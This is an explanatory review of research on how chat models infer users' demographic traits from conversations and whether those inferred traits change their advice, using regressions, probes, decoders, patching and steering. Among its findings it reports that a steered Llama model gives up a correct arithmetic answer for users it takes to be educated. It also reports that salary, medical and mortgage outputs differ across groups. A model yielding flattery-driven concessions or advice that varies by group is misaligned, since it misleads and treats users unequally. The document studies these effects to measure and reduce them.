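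$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction. The first penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero, and the second keeps the estimates steady when features overlap, as topic and vocabulary do.

Topic features were usually the strongest predictors. For Llama's salary recommendations after Community Alignment conversations, the average coefficient was about $700 for topics and $31 for demographic traits, and the whole regression explained 78% of the variance. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of tight budgets or job hunting. The pattern was less consistent in PRISM, where Qwen's salary recommendations depended more on vocabulary and on how concrete the language was. The same topic could also have opposite effects on different models. After conversations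 about abortion, Gemma's legal answers favored the user more often and Qwen's less often.

The team also compared pairs of PRISM users. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users, depending on whether they belonged to the same demographic group and whether they had discussed the same topic.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
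| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

For two members of the same group, discussing different topics adds $194 to the average difference. Belonging to different groups adds $25 when two people discussed the same topic and $4 when they discussed different ones. Topic therefore seems to matter about eight times as much as group, or more.

These figures make group look less important than it is, because the average difference between pairs barely responds to small gaps between group averages. If recommendations within each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the group averages are $\delta$ apart, the average difference between members of different groups is roughly

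$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(1+\frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)$$

as long as $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The $1,483 in the table implies a $\sigma$ of about $1,314. An extra $25 then corresponds to a gap of about $340 between group averages, and an extra $194 to a gap of about $950 between topic averages. On this estimate topic still matters more, but by a factor of three, not eight.

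The table also shows that group and topic leave most of the difference in recommendations unexplained. Recommendations to two people from the same group who discussed the same topic still differed by $1,483 on average, which is 88% of the difference between people who shared neither. Part of the reason may be that the 22 topics are broad and based only on the opening message.

### Stated and implied identity

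Models respond more strongly to an identity the user states than to one the conversation implies. Weeber and colleagues also used real PRISM conversations as cues. These led to significant differences between groups in 9 of 24 combinations of task and trait, less than half as many as plain statements. In only two of the nine, another cue produced exactly the same pattern of differences. When users stated their age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older people, the opposite of what Kearney and colleagues found with conversation histories.

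Weeber and colleagues suggest that models take a stated trait as a request to use it, and don't connect a conversation history with the same trait. Their experiment doesn't show what in the histories the models respond to, because they used only five conversations per group and didn't control the content. A single chat about an unusual subject could have shifted a group's average.

Tonneau and colleagues used conversation histories from PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, they could compare Black and white users who had started from the same prompt. When asked to guess the user's race, the models answered "Black" for fewer than 2% of the histories from Black users. The researchers also calculated how much each cue changed the answer to every question and correlated these changes. Across all cues, the correlation was about 0.98 between Black and white users who gave the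 same kind of cue, but 0.66 between users of the same race who gave different kinds. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it was meant to convey.

A correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean that the two groups got equal advice, because correlation ignores constant differences. If a model took $500 off every salary it recommended to Black users, the correlation would not change. Comparing average answers directly gives better evidence, and for conversation histories this comparison showed little or no difference between Black and white users in most cases.

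People seldom state their gender or age to a chatbot. Zaman and Garimella examined 1.24 million ChatGPT messages and found that about a third contained personal information, but only 0.3% of those revealed the user's gender and 1.5% their age. So experiments that state a user's identity show how a model responds to that information, but they are a poor guide to how often it treats people differently in ordinary use.

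### Topic as a proxy

One possible reading of these results is that the models mostly aren't stereotyping their users. A model that recommends a lower salary after a chat about job hunting would then be letting irrelevant text influence a number, without forming any opinion of the person, which is a failure of reliability rather than fairness. An attempt to fix the problem with instructions is consistent with this reading, but it is weak evidence either way. Neplenbroek and Sarti's team told Llama and Qwen to reflect on biases from "inferred or stated user characteristics" and to be fair to every group. The number of significant differences fell from 16 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for benefits, and it stayed at 18 for salaries, where the average gap went from $334 to $336. The instruction may have had little effect on benefits and salaries because the models weren't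 using the user's characteristics, or because they were using them and couldn't stop when told to.

A bigger problem for this reading is that a model can use the topic to form its impression. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested treated questions about Linux, software engineering and finance as signs of a man when it explained its guesses about gender. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. If a model mistakes women who ask about Linux for men, and gives them the advice it would give men, a regression on users' actual gender will show a strong effect of topic and no effect of gender. The regressions in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* used self-reported traits, so they can't rule this out.

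Tonneau and colleagues included the model's own guess of the user's race in a regression, alongside the race the cue was meant to signal and the readability of the prompt. The guess predicted the answers in seven of nine combinations of model and task. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by $1,239 depending on the race it guessed, but by a statistically insignificant $238 depending on the race the cue was meant to signal. These results show that the user's real or intended race is a poor substitute for the model's impression of it. They don't prove that the guess caused the difference, since something else in the prompt could have affected both, and readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

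Unequal advice can also do harm when the model has formed no impression of the user. PRISM participants in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more than participants elsewhere did, and after those conversations the models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor for the same symptoms. Missing that recommendation does a user elsewhere the same harm whether the cause is the topic or an impression of them. But topic is a loose proxy for the group a user belongs to. Kirk and Whitefield's team found that every PRISM topic attracted a diverse set of people, so many users will get the advice typical of a group they don't belong to.

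Topics appear to explain little of the gap between groups. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic traits by only 15% on average. The reported reductions average about 9% in PRISM, where participants chose their topics, and 21% in Community Alignment, where three quarters of the conversations began with a preset prompt. If differences in what people choose to discuss were the main cause of the gap, the reduction should be larger in PRISM. Groups also differed significantly about as often in both datasets, in 56% and 57% of comparisons.

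These figures don't refute the proxy explanation. PRISM's broad topics may miss finer differences in what people discussed, and participants in Community Alignment still wrote every message after the first (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). But while there is good evidence that topic affects an individual's answer more than group membership does, there is much weaker evidence that topic is why the groups' averages differ.

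### Questions the users never asked

In all of the experiments with conversation histories, the researchers added questions that the users hadn't asked. For example, a PRISM participant in Kenya might chat about religion, and the researchers would then add a question about what salary to request from a technology company in Seattle. The added question can contradict what the conversation implies about the user, and its wording is the same for every user. Real users would word it in their own way, which would give the model further cues.

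It isn't clear which way this distorts the results. An abrupt change of subject may lead a model to ignore the earlier conversation, and the experiments would then understate its influence. In real use, the earlier conversation is also more likely to be relevant. Someone who asks about salaries after an hour of job hunting may have mentioned their experience or the offers they have turned down, and a good answer should reflect these. An experiment with unrelated questions can't distinguish that kind of tailoring from bias.

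Researchers could get better evidence by taking real conversations in which people go on to ask for advice and changing only the earlier turns. They could also run a more direct test on the existing data. Participants in the English part of Community Alignment contributed about 22 conversations each, so researchers could check whether the answers are more similar across one person's conversations on different topics than across different people's conversations on those topics. If they are, something about the person is affecting the answers beyond the topic. That could be the model's impression of the person or a writing style that affects the answers directly.

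## Reading the impression from the model's activations

Comparing answers can show that something about a conversation affects them, but it can't separate the effects of the model's impression of the user from those of the user's writing style. Researchers have four main ways to look for the impression itself: ask the model about the user, compare the probabilities it gives to different trait words, train a linear probe on its activations, or train a second model to answer questions about those activations.

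All four methods will produce a reading for almost any conversation, whether or not the model has formed an impression, so the readings need checking against something other than the user's real traits. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks them against the model's *revealed belief*. The model answers follow-up questions whose answers depend on the trait, and another model judges which trait those answers assume. If the user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

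The follow-up question can itself create the assumption. When the Transluce researchers asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations from PRISM, they found only two requests without a strong bias of this kind, one for a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user and one for an obituary. Even these worked only for gender, and only with the smaller of the two models.

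### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model, "What gender do you think I am?" After PRISM conversations, Llama 3.1 8B named the user's real gender 56% of the time. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did so 26% of the time when it could answer freely and 6% when it had to pick from a list. A lack of information can't explain the larger model's scores, because random guessing would do better. Its training probably discouraged it from guessing people's gender, so a model's refusal to answer is weak evidence that it has no impression. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

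Multiple-choice questions have the advantage of giving a probability for every option. But models tend to favor particular positions in the list, so Holmov and colleagues put each question in at least four ways and rotate the options until every value has appeared under every letter. They then average over the $L$ layouts:

$$b(v)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}p_i(\text{the letter that stands for }v)$$

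If a model gives "female" a probability of 80% when it is option A and 40% when it is option B, the average is 60%, so most of the apparent confidence in the 80% came from the letter A.

Asking a model about its user can also produce a guess that the model would not otherwise have made. *DAIQ* (2025) gives models questions that contain no demographic information and tells them to infer the writer's traits and give a reason. The right response is to abstain. A model that names a gender anyway will stereotype people on request, but it may not have made the guess before it was asked.

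### Comparing the probabilities of trait words

A tester can avoid a refusal by never letting the model answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues add the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation and look up the probability of each possible next word. They convert this to *surprisal*, which is high for improbable words:

$$\text{surprisal}(w)=-\log p(w\mid \text{conversation, unfinished sentence})$$

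The reading is the group with the lowest surprisal. If a group has several names, such as "teenager" and "adolescent", its surprisal is the lowest among them. For example, if "teenager" has a probability of 2% and "adult" 1%, their surprisals are 3.9 and 4.6 (using natural logarithms). The reading is then "teenager", even though the model would probably have continued with something else, such as "unclear".

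This makes surprisal sensitive to weak impressions. In conversations where users stated their socioeconomic status and then talked about neutral subjects for six rounds, the correct group still had the lowest surprisal at least 99% of the time in all three models. For gender, the figure was 69% in Gemma 2 9B.

The drawback is that one group always comes out lowest, even if the model has no impression at all. Some words are also more common than others, so "adult" may beat "child" after any conversation. The remedy is to compare the result with a neutral conversation $c_0$ that ends in the same unfinished sentence $s$:

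$$\log p(w\mid c,s)-\log p(w\mid c_0,s)$$

A positive value means that conversation $c$ made the word more likely than the neutral conversation did. Neplenbroek and colleagues make a similar comparison by counting how often each group wins after stereotypical and neutral conversations. But the unfinished sentence still prompts the model to guess, so surprisal, like asking, may measure an impression that the model forms only because the tester raised the subject.

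### Training a linear probe

Asking the model and measuring surprisal both depend on what the model is about to write. A linear probe uses the activations directly, so it can find information that doesn't reach the output.

To train a probe, a tester runs the model on many conversations and saves a vector $h$ from each, taken from one layer at one token. Testers usually use the last token, because a chat model computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, and only the last token's vector can draw on the whole conversation. This can be the last token of the user's message or of an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". The added sentence usually makes the trait easier to read, but it also prompts the model to infer the trait, so a probe at the end of the user's message is closer to ordinary use.

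Which layer to use is an empirical question. Testers often fit a probe at every layer and choose among them using conversations set aside for the purpose. The probe itself computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ for each group $k$ and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}}$$

Training picks the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$ that minimize

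$$-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of conversation $i$. The left-hand term penalizes low probabilities for the correct label, and the right-hand term discourages large weights. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose. A more powerful classifier might work out the user's age for itself from traces of the words, and its success would then say little about the model.

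Even a simple probe that sorts vectors of 4,096 numbers into four age groups has 16,388 weights to fit. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on 442 to 1,282 introductions per trait. A probe with more weights than examples can usually fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on held-out conversations. Those conversations should also be of a different kind from the training data, not just another random sample from the same source, since Holmov and colleagues' probes for planted cues did badly on natural conversations.

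A probe's labels determine what it learns to detect. If they record the user's real gender, the probe learns whatever in the activations correlates with real gender, even where the model has it wrong. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead label each introduction with the trait it states, and add a "no information" class for introductions that state nothing. Without this class, a probe has to assign every user to a group. Even with it, the probes for Llama and Gemma increasingly classified users as children as neutral conversations went on. The models may have started treating these users as children, or the probes may have misclassified text unlike the introductions they were trained on, and the probes' output would be the same either way.

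Holmov and colleagues use the model's own multiple-choice answers as labels, which fits the definition of an impression better. Probes trained this way on natural conversations scored between 0.70 and 0.72 out of 1 on other natural conversations, and between 0.58 and 0.72 on conversations with planted cues. But any faults in the model's answers carry over to the labels. If the model's training makes it choose "apolitical" for everyone, the probe will learn to predict "apolitical".

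Defaults can inflate these scores more widely. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average of all their users, the result for each of the three models was a male, European, middle-income, apolitical person. A probe that always named this default could be right most of the time without distinguishing any user from another, so they, too, report an F1 score that weights all groups equally.

### The probes behind the 2024 dashboard

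In an influential early study from 2024, Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B and used them to build a dashboard that shows users the model's impression of them. To get many conversations with users whose traits were known, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They released between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait.

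Researchers trained two kinds of probe. *Reading probes* used activations taken after an added sentence about the user, and their accuracy ranged from 0.94 for gender to 0.98 for age. *Control probes* used activations from the end of the user's own message, and their accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. Always guessing the most common group would have given an accuracy of 0.50 for gender, 0.25 for age and 0.33 for the other two traits.

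The labels were the traits the role-players were told to portray. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain what the role-players put into the text. A model could hardly continue a conversation sensibly without some record of its text.

### A decoder that answers questions in words

A probe can predict only the attribute it was trained on. Choi and colleagues instead trained a *decoder*, a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt begins with a row of question marks as long as the user's message. While the decoder processes this row, the software replaces the decoder's activations with those saved from the original model. The researchers' question follows, and the decoder answers it without receiving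 the user's words as text.

For training data, they wrote about 400,000 pairs of messages. In each pair, the developer's instructions reveal a trait of the user ("You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month") and the user asks something that depends on it ("How many calories should I be eating per day?"). They kept a pair only if the model's answer reflected the trait. About 20% passed for the 8B model and 26% for the 70B model. This filter is the best part of the design because it removes the many cases in which the model received the information but didn't visibly use it. They saved activations only from the user's question, so the decoder couldn't copy the trait from the instructions. They excluded six of the 80 kinds of trait, including gender and age, from the main decoder's training.

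On PRISM conversations, the 8B decoder matched the user's real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real gender. This is encouraging, because a method that reads impressions should match the model's assumptions more often than the facts. However, the 73% covers only conversations in which the fact box and the obituary assumed the same gender, and these are probably easier. It also needs a baseline, because a decoder that always answered "male" would have scored 70% if the model had assumed "male" in 70% of these conversations.

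The 70B decoder matched the user's real gender only 47% of the time, which was better than asking the 70B model but no better than a coin toss. For traits other than gender, multiple-choice questions often did as well as the decoder, which is a reason to use the simpler method when the trait isn't sensitive.

The researchers also intervened on the activations to test whether changing the decoder's reading would change the model's behavior. In one experiment, they adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, such as "male" instead of "female", and then ran the original model with the altered activations. This worked fairly well with a decoder that read every layer. With one that read only a middle layer, the decoder's answer changed but the model's behavior mostly didn't. The adjustments had changed the reading without changing the impression behind the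 model's answers. Anyone who adjusts a model until a detector gives the desired result may likewise change only the detector's reading.

In the other experiment, the researchers found individual units in the network that influenced which country the model assumed for the user: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They strengthened these units while the model processed users' descriptions of themselves, such as one from a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew. The model's answers shifted towards the chosen country, and the outputs of both kinds of decoder tracked the shift fairly closely, although neither had been trained on this kind of change.

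The most obvious objection to decoders is that a decoder is itself a language model, so it might recover the word "kimchi" from the activations and infer "Korean" even if the original model hadn't. In the experiment with the units, the decoder's reading changed even though the text stayed the same, so the decoder wasn't relying on the words alone. But the test covered only three countries and used hand-picked units and short synthetic descriptions that made the trait easy to infer. It provides little evidence about how much the decoder infers for itself from real conversations with subtler cues.

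Later work extends the idea beyond users. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a decoder to predict a model's behavior through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. *Activation Oracles* trains general-purpose decoders and tests them on tasks such as recovering a secret word that a model's outputs hint at but never contain.

### How well the wording alone predicts the trait

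A role-played teenager may mention homework and a role-played pensioner may mention grandchildren, so any classifier that sees the words could tell them apart. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well wording alone distinguishes the role-played users in Chen and colleagues' data by training a classifier on the text, without a language model. Its inputs were single words, pairs of neighboring words, and runs of two to four characters, with less weight on those found in nearly every conversation. Garg trained it on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

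| Trait | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for the text-only classifier, and every control probe scores below the classifier's own score. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's turns, so it wasn't relying on how the chatbot replied. When Garg trained it on the conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. It had evidently learned, in part, the style of the model playing the user.

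Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score achievable from some restricted information $O$, and the *ceiling* is the best score achievable from the full input $I$. The *headroom* is the gap between them. For a trait $T$ measured on a numerical scale, the floor is the share of its variance that $O$ can explain:

$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

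The ceiling replaces $O$ with $I$. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. The share of the headroom that the probe recovers is then

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The true ceiling for these conversations is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the rounded scores give

$$U=\frac{0.94-0.92}{1-0.92}=\frac{0.02}{0.08}=0.25$$

Garg reports 0.27, calculated from unrounded scores. Rounding makes little difference here, but it could have made much more. A floor that rounds to 0.92 and a probe score that rounds to 0.94 are compatible with any $U$ from 0.13 to 0.35. For age, the rounded scores give 0, while the published value is 0.11. Sampling error has an even larger effect, since moving the gender floor across its 95% interval lowers $U$ from 0.45 to 0. Because the floor leaves so little room for improvement, a two-point difference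 looks like a quarter of what the probe could have found. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores for these traits and ignoring $U$.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor refute that the model has a user model. A count of words and characters already predicts age with 98% accuracy, so a probe could score 0.98 whether the model has an excellent impression of the user's age or none at all.

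The floor is a fair comparison even though no probe can get more information about the user out of the activations than the text contains. It measures how easily a simple classifier can learn the trait from the text, given the same training examples as the probe. If the probe does better, the model has added something, either knowledge from its training or some computation on the words. A stronger classifier would raise the floor, and a large enough one would be a language model making the same inference about the user. Garg advises stating the baseline before seeing the probe scores and, where there is no single right choice, reporting several of increasing strength.

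Some probes do easily outperform a text-only classifier. Garg also examined probes by Marks and Tegmark that predict whether a statement is true. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, these probes scored 0.97, while a text-only classifier trained and tested the same way scored 0.49, which is no better than chance. Wording that gives away the answer about numbers is useless for translations, so the probes must rely on something more general. A similar test would suit user traits. When trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, the text-only classifier scores 0.76 for gender, which leaves a probe three times as much room to improve on it as the original split does.

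### Separating the user from the words

The best data for a probe are conversations that use the same words but differ in the user's trait. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) give an example in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. Their probe for socioeconomic status classified someone who wrote "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy. To test whether it was responding to the user or to the brand, they took the sentences "I have a … car" and "George told me his friend has a … car" and filled in brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce.

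Let $s$ be the probe's score for "wealthy" before its conversion to a probability. The quantity of interest is how much more the brand matters when the user owns the car:

$$D=[s(\text{I, Rolls})-s(\text{I, Kia})]-[s(\text{George, Rolls})-s(\text{George, Kia})]$$

A linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word and each pair of neighboring words must give $D=0$, because the brand is never next to the owner in these sentences, so changing the brand changes both scores by the same amount. A probe with a clearly positive $D$ therefore uses something that such a classifier can't. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that their probe did track the user. They also tried "My dad has a … car", where some effect of the brand is reasonable because a father's wealth is evidence about his child's circumstances.

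A few sentence patterns about cars are a narrow basis for a general claim. Understanding any text also involves keeping track of who owns what, so $D$ can be positive even if the model never uses that information to form a view of its user.

Another approach is to train probes on explicit statements and test them on indirect cues. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on introductions that state the user's race, then tested them on conversations that only mentioned foods, hobbies and similar items. Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. A text-only classifier trained on the same introductions would have learned to rely on the word "Asian", and would have had little basis for associating miso soup with Asian users.

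The text-only floor should therefore be low in this experiment, but the probe may still have been detecting an association between miso soup and Asia instead of an impression of the user. The Rolls-Royce test would help distinguish the two. If "My flatmate often eats miso soup" moves the reading as far as "I often eat miso soup" does, the probe is detecting the association.

### A checklist for probe results

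Someone judging a claim that a probe has found a model's impression of its users should look for the following.

1. The labels record what the model takes the user to be. If they record the user's real trait, or one that a role-player had instructions to portray, the result needs a separate check against the model's own assumptions, such as its revealed beliefs.
2. The researchers chose the layer, the token and any other settings on different conversations from the ones they report. Picking the best of forty layers on the test data inflates the score.
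3. The test conversations come from different people, sentence templates and role-playing models than the training ones, and at least some come from real users.
4. The report gives a text-only floor for exactly the same training and test conversations, with confidence intervals for both scores, along with the score from always naming the most common group. If there is little headroom, it compares raw scores and doesn't rely on $U$.
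5. Adding the activations to the text-only classifier's inputs makes its predictions better. This is fairer to the probe than comparing the two separately, because activations can add something new even if they have lost some detail about the wording.
6. The probe has a "no information" option, and the report shows how often it names a group anyway after conversations without cues.
7. Some of the test data don't give the trait away through wording. For Tomás, the sewing novice, a tester could compare "I want to get into clothing design" with "My sister wants to get into clothing design", and do the same with a stereotypically male hobby. The hobby should change the reading of the user's gender much more when it is the user's own.
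8. The result holds without an added sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". If the trait can be read only after that sentence, the model may not work it out in ordinary conversation.

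## Testing whether the internal impression causes the answer

A probe that beats its text-only baseline shows that a model's activations carry information about the user, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Training on text rewards a model for computing anything that might help predict a later word. A model could infer that Tomás, the sewing novice, is a man because this helps it predict pronouns, and still recommend the same sewing machine it would recommend to a woman.

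Researchers found unused information in earlier language models too. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed grammatical properties from a model's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing information about the grammatical relations between words lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points. The model did not use phrase markers, although a probe could read them.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the White-named ones. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last. The names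 belonged to applicants, not to the person using the model, but a model's activations could also differ between groups of users even when its answers barely do.

A low probe score doesn't prove that a trait has no effect on the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and found that replacing some middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes could read little about the count from those activations. To find out whether an impression affects the answer, a tester has to change the impression without changing the conversation's text.

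### Patching activations between matched conversations

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Yan and colleagues used it to find the layers through which a cue affects film recommendations. For each layer, they took three steps:

1. Run the model on the conversation with the cue and save the last token's vector at that layer.
2. Run the model on the matched neutral conversation and record the probability of every possible next token.
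3. Run the neutral conversation again, but replace the last token's vector at that layer with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.

If the patched run gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the conversation with the cue, the copied vector was enough to transfer the cue's effect. Yan and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common:

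$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{m(t)}+\frac12\sum_t q(t)\log\frac{q(t)}{m(t)},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

The layer's score is the share of the original difference that patching closes:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\,p_{\text{cue}})}{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{cue}},\,p_{\text{neutral}})+0.005}$$

The 0.005 keeps the score stable when the two conversations hardly differ. For example, if the divergence is 0.30 before patching and 0.09 after it, the score is 0.70.

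A high score doesn't show that the layer contains an impression of the user, because patching replaces the whole vector, including whatever the model has computed about the topic. The score will also be high near the end of the network whatever the cue. If a tester replaces the last token's entire vector in the final layer, the score will be close to 1 because nothing from the neutral conversation can then affect the next token.

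### Adding or removing a direction

Steering and projection are more selective, because they change the activations only along a direction associated with the trait. Researchers usually get this direction either by subtracting the average activations for one group of conversations from the average for another, or by using the weights of a probe. Dividing the direction by its length gives a unit vector $v$. For an activation vector $h$, the dot product $h\cdot v$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$, and researchers use this value as a reading of the trait.

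Steering adds a chosen amount $a$ of the direction, and projection removes all of it:

$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+a\,v\qquad\qquad h_{\text{projected}}=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, with $h=(2,1,3)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8,0)$. The reading is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8+3\times0=2$. Projection subtracts $2v=(1.2,1.6,0)$ from $h$ and leaves $(0.8,-0.6,3)$, whose reading is $0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0$. Steering the original $h$ with $a=2$ gives $(3.2,2.6,3)$, whose reading is 4.

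Projection can also disturb other traits. If a second trait has the direction $w=(0,1,0)$, its reading changes from 1 to −0.6, because $v$ and $w$ overlap. A reading of zero also isn't necessarily neutral. If men average 6 and women average 2 on some direction, zero is below even the women's average. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that plain projection left some models unable to give a valid answer in hiring tests. They instead moved the reading to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, which would be 4 in this example.

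Steering tests whether a direction can change the answer. To test whether the ordinary answer depends on that direction, researchers use projection. In the mortgage study, applicants' names made no difference to approvals, but steering did. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White names and steered Gemma's activations towards the average for Black names. At the strongest setting, in some of the middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

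That setting added 40 times the average difference between the groups. The average difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation vector, so the addition was about 40%, which no change of name would produce. The result shows that someone could make the model discriminate by tampering with it, but not that it discriminates in ordinary use.

The effect also depended on the direction of steering. Steering Black-named applications towards the White average changed few of Gemma's decisions, while in Qwen 2.5 14B, decisions on Black-named applications were easier to change than those on White-named ones. A tester who steers in only one direction could therefore miss an effect.

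Steering needs to be compared with another disturbance of the same size, because any large enough push will change some answers. Holmov and colleagues compared three kinds of direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The first came from a compressed version of the activations, trained to reproduce the model's answers about the user when inserted into a copy of the model that lacked the conversation. Steering along this direction changed 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user to the chosen value, compared with 21% for an ordinary difference of averages and 13% for a random direction. In Qwen3 8B, the random direction changed 27%.

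These figures describe the model's answers to questions about the user. For open-ended requests, Holmov and colleagues give examples of the effect of steering, such as a story whose main character changes. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which steers answers towards individual users' preferences, adds two useful comparisons: steering with a different user's direction, and steering with the user's own direction with its sign reversed.

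### Mediation analysis

A cue can affect an answer through the model's impression of the user or by some other route. *Mediation analysis* separates the two. Let $Y(c,z)$ be the average answer to a conversation with cue $c$ when a tester sets the impression to the value that cue $z$ would normally produce. With 1 for the cue of interest and 0 for the comparison,

$$\text{total effect}=Y(1,1)-Y(0,0),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)$$

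The indirect effect is the part that passes through the impression. To estimate it, a tester can run the comparison conversation and copy over only the component along the trait's direction:

$$h_0+\big[(h_1-h_0)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Suppose a model recommends a skirt or dress to 30% of users who mention netball and 20% of users who mention rugby. The tester replaces the gender reading in the rugby conversation with the one from the netball conversation, and the share rises to 26%. The gender direction therefore accounts for six of the ten points. The other four may come from a word association, since netball players often wear skirts. The direct effect, $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$, measures the cue's effect through other routes, but it needn't equal four points, because the cue and the impression can strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

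In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied mediation analysis to several open-weight chat models. The team, which also built the 2024 dashboard, studied age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in two steps. First, they used linear probes trained on role-played conversations to measure how a user's traits affect the activations, and deleted individual words from the user's messages to see how much each one changed the probe's reading. Then they shifted the activations along the probe's direction and compared the models' answers to 120 requests.

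The answers changed substantially, in the same way as when the researchers stated the trait in the conversation. As they gradually raised the model's internal reading of the user's socioeconomic status, the model suggested more expensive items. This gradual response is better evidence that the impression causes the answer than a single large change, which might come from damage to the model. The gender probe was also 89.5% accurate on Reddit comments by real people, so it had learned more than the habits of the role-players, though a text-only baseline for those comments would show how much more.

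The weakness of this design is that it shows separately that cues change the reading and that changing the reading changes the answer. In the second step, the tester may change the reading by much more than any cue does. If mentioning rugby changes the gender reading by 0.1 and the tester changes it by 5, the experiment doesn't show that rugby affects the answer through the reading. Copying the reading from a matched conversation avoids this problem because it uses the amount the cue produced.

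The same kind of steering also affects whether a model stands by a correct answer. In *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, a user disputes Llama 2 13B's correct answer to a simple arithmetic problem. The model almost always gives in when steered toward the impression that the user is educated, and usually keeps its answer when steered toward the impression that the user is uneducated. Whether models refuse a request also varies with who the user seems to be, according to Holmov and colleagues and *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*.

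### Film recommendations in five models

Yan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether implied traits affect answers through the model's activations. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched conversations. In the versions with cues, each of the user's five messages mentioned something associated with one group, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference. The nine groups were Black, Asian and white users; men and women; and children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 at a temperature of zero.

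They scored the recommendations in two ways. One was the distance between the films' plot summaries, as computed by a separate language model. The other was the share of the five films that GPT-4o tagged as associated with the group, minus the share in the neutral conversation. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's tags 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and only 63% for age.

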